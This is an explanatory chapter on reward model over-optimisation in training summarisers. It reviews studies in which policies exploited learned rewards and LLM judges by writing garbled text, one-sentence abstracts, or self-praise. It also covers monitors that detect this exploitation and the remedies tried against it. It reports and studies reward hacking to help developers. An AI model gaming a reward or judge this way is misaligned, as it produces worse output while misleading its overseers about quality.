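| Type of edit | People preferred the edit | 6.7B reward model | 1.3B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
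| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% | 86.8% |

People also preferred the lengthening edits more often, perhaps because adding a missing fact improves a summary more than cutting an unnecessary phrase. The reward models valued these edits about as much as people did, but they undervalued good cuts by 10 to 13 points. Training on such a reward encourages brevity less than readers would like, and the trained policies did tend to write close to the 48-token limit.

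### Pushing the reward too far

To test how much optimisation a reward model can withstand, Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier version with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about three-quarters of the data. They trained policies against it with progressively weaker drift penalties. For example, lowering the penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the references.

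Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the model predicted continued gains, but labelers liked the summaries less and less. Eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference, so a developer who followed them would have chosen the worse policy.

The team printed some summaries from a policy at a KL of about 250. They are long and barely readable, though the team noted that they still convey the rough gist of each post. The summary of a Reddit user's post about wanting to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continues with a string of question marks, more misspellings and some swearing. Several others end in "pls halp". The summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate who pockets rent and a colleague who watches Netflix at work all contain the same phrase about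 a "reasonable compromise offer".

A likely reason is that the labelers had compared only fairly ordinary summaries, so the reward model had no examples from which to learn that "pls halp" is bad. The policies in the team's main results stayed at a KL of 14 to 18 and wrote normal English. A learned reward also withstood optimisation better than ROUGE. Its best-of-N curve did peak, but later and at a higher level than the curve for ROUGE.

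### The shape of the curve

Tracing this curve precisely would take very many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold model's scores for the policies' responses.

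Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The change in the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The team fitted the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the drift penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The team chose the best-of-N formula using at most 1,000 draws, and it also predicted the results for 60,000.

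Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for best-of-N at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. If best-of-N quality peaked at 64 draws, the formula would predict that the whole gain is lost only at about 900,000 draws, so a developer is unlikely to reach that point by accident. But an ordinary reinforcement learning run covers much larger KL distances.

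In the simple model used earlier for ROUGE, random errors in the score shrink the gain from selection but never reverse it, so they would not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for independent, normally distributed errors, and conclude that something else must cause the decline. They attribute it mainly to optimised outputs being unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better in every training comparison, a reward model could learn that longer is always better, even though that stops being true at some length.

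Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but training on four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. A larger policy gained less from the reward but did not over-optimise more.

These curves show how far a small model departs from a larger "gold" model that stands in for human judgement. If the gold model overvalued length, the extra length would count as real quality. Its labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas human labelers often disagree. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their set-up leaves out is the mismatch between labels and what people want. Over-optimisation of a reward learned from people could therefore start sooner than the curves suggest.

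### Dropping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the human choices without a separate reward model. It minimises the same loss as before, with $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid a)/\pi_0(y\mid a)\big)$ in place of $r(a,y)$. Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and training makes the ratio larger for the preferred summary than for the rejected one.

Learning the reward from human judgements doesn't remove the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two variants. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the reference summaries. As the models moved further from the starting model, their win rates generally rose and then fell. With a loose limit on this drift, the best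 results came after only a quarter of the training data. One variant, IPO, showed little or no over-optimisation at the largest size.

The reinforcement-learning formula from the 2022 study fitted these win rates well, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. This evidence is closer to summarisation than the 2022 experiments, but it again uses a model, GPT-4, in place of readers.

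### Is a reward model just another metric?

Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of thing. Both take text and return a score meant to match human judgement, and developers of both must choose whom to ask for judgements and what to ask them. Both also pick up accidental patterns, such as scoring long or confident-sounding text higher. Yet in a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total.

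Gehrmann points out that the OpenAI study compared human preferences with ROUGE but not with metrics that compare meaning, such as those built on BERT. The study shows that a reward model beat ROUGE, length and copying, but not how much better it is than the best metric available at the time.

Two tests give good reason to try existing metrics before building something new, though they don't show that existing metrics are generally better. In the first, a metric trained for one question did better than prompted language models on SEAHORSE's judgements of whether an article supports a summary. In the second, a small translation metric from 2022 was tested on a reward-model benchmark, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. It was right 86% of the time for English into Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, and came within a point of the best language model for English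 into German. For translations into English it was far behind, at 59% against 71% and 77%.

Gehrmann acknowledges that metrics and reward models differ. A metric usually measures one narrow quality under a standard definition, so different organisations can compare scores. A general reward model has to cover many tasks, as well as one company's rules on matters such as which requests to refuse. A summariser's reward model covers only one task, so this difference mostly disappears and the argument fits summarisation especially well.

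He also opposes merging the two, because a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A developer who trains a summariser on one score should judge the result with another, preferably one with different faults.

### Rubrics and judges as rewards

Collecting tens of thousands of human choices is expensive, so developers increasingly use an LLM judge as the reward. The judge scores each output against a rubric, which is a list of criteria the developers write. This can fail if the rubric leaves something out or the judge is biased.

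Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *ACTG-ARL*, encountered the first problem when they trained a model to write artificial scientific abstracts. Each prompt specified eight attributes, such as the research area, the organism and the type of experiment, and the reward was the share of attributes that a language model found in the text. The policy learned to write only a single sentence. One of these outputs, about memory in fruit fly larvae, matched all eight attributes in 16 words. Real abstracts in that collection average about 300 tokens.

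The judge may have applied the criteria correctly. None of the eight required the text to read like an abstract, and one required it to mention no specific disease, which is easy to satisfy by writing very little. A very short text could also score well on a rubric for news summaries that checked only for faithfulness and a few key names.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied biased judges by adding a known bias to the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow instructions and answer health questions. A larger Qwen model scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature: certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, or praise for itself. Because the team knew the score without the bonus, they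 could see when the policy began to optimise for the bonus.

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The last column gives the policy's score on a separate benchmark for the same kind of task.

| Task | Rewarded habit | Step at which exploitation began | Benchmark score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 27.3 |
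| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Training without any bonus raised the instruction score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the health score from 42.8 to 47.4. All six exploiting policies scored lower than the policies trained without a bonus, and four scored below the untrained model. Self-praise took the longest to appear and lowered scores the most on both tasks.

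The policy picked up a habit sooner if good answers already tended to have it, presumably because ordinary training was already making the habit more common. Length fits this description, since longer summaries often cover more. If the pattern carries over to summarisation, a judge's preference for length would be among the first biases a summariser exploits.

Wang and colleagues deliberately added these biases and gave them a large bonus, so the experiment can't show how often an ordinary judge causes such damage. They cite other recent projects that encountered length bias, self-praise and flattery without planting them. They did not test summaries or a remedy.

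### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

A drift penalty mainly determines where on the curve training stops. Gao and colleagues found that policies at the same distance from the starting model had the same gold score whether or not they had trained with a penalty. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as early stopping would. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings. A penalty is still an easy way to protect against the kind of text that the 2020 policy wrote at a KL of 250.

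Early stopping works only if the developer can find the point where quality peaks, and the reward can't be used to find it because it keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. Rafailov and colleagues found that the usual training statistics didn't solve this problem. Among models of the same size, the loss and the accuracy on pairs of summaries were both poor predictors of which checkpoint would win more comparisons. The dependable method is to have people compare summaries from several checkpoints.

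A developer might use software to decide when to look. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches the training logs for a change in the policy's behaviour, without access to the hidden bonus. Over the six runs in the table, its estimate of when exploitation began was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed three of the six. But each run contained a single planted behaviour, which is probably easier to detect than several natural ones developing together.

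Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training of their 2.8-billion-parameter model. Win rates adjusted for length went up, but quality still peaked and then fell, and close to the starting model the corrected version did worse than the ordinary one. The policy evidently had other shortcuts. Length control is still useful for developers who want short summaries, but it can't be relied on to prevent over-optimisation.

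Combining the reward with ordinary fine-tuning has produced better results. Hu and colleagues used this approach to stop their policy from writing one-sentence abstracts. They sampled several abstracts for each prompt from the starting model, kept the one that met the most criteria, and trained the policy to imitate the kept abstracts while also optimizing the reward. The weight on imitation started high and gradually fell. The new policy met the criteria about as well as the one that wrote single sentences, and its text remained similar to real abstracts by an automatic measure. Similarly, Paulus and colleagues found in 2017 that adding the log loss to a ROUGE reward kept the summaries readable. Because the method keeps the policy close to its examples, it also preserves their faults, so using examples from XSum would bring back the unsupported details.

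Fresh comparisons address the cause most directly, because they train the reward model on what the policy writes now. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need with an experiment on translating video subtitles. It trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations from a weaker model's, and the reward model was 99.5% accurate on the two models' original output. When the weaker model trained against it, the rewards climbed steadily, but the translations began to include things nobody had said in the video. GPT-4o's ratings of them rose at first and then fell.

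Li and colleagues then retrained the reward model in every round on the policy's latest translations, along with some older ones. Training was still unstable, so they also had the reward model predict each translation's BLEU score. The full method beat their translation baselines, but the gain can't be credited to the fresh comparisons alone.

Stiennon and colleagues had worked in rounds too. Of the roughly 17,600 comparisons they added for their final reward model, about 15,000 included at least one summary optimised against the previous version. They ran the severe over-optimisation test only on the older model, so the study doesn't measure how much this helped. Gao and colleagues offer a prediction. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their formula gives a final score higher by

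$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k.$$

Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, and the benefit is greatest for policies that move far from their starting point. The formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The team did not test these assumptions.

Collecting new comparisons can't correct a bias that the labelers share. Crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed more false statements when the text sounded assertive. If labelers do the same in every round, each new reward model will learn not to penalize confident errors, and training can push the policy toward writing them.
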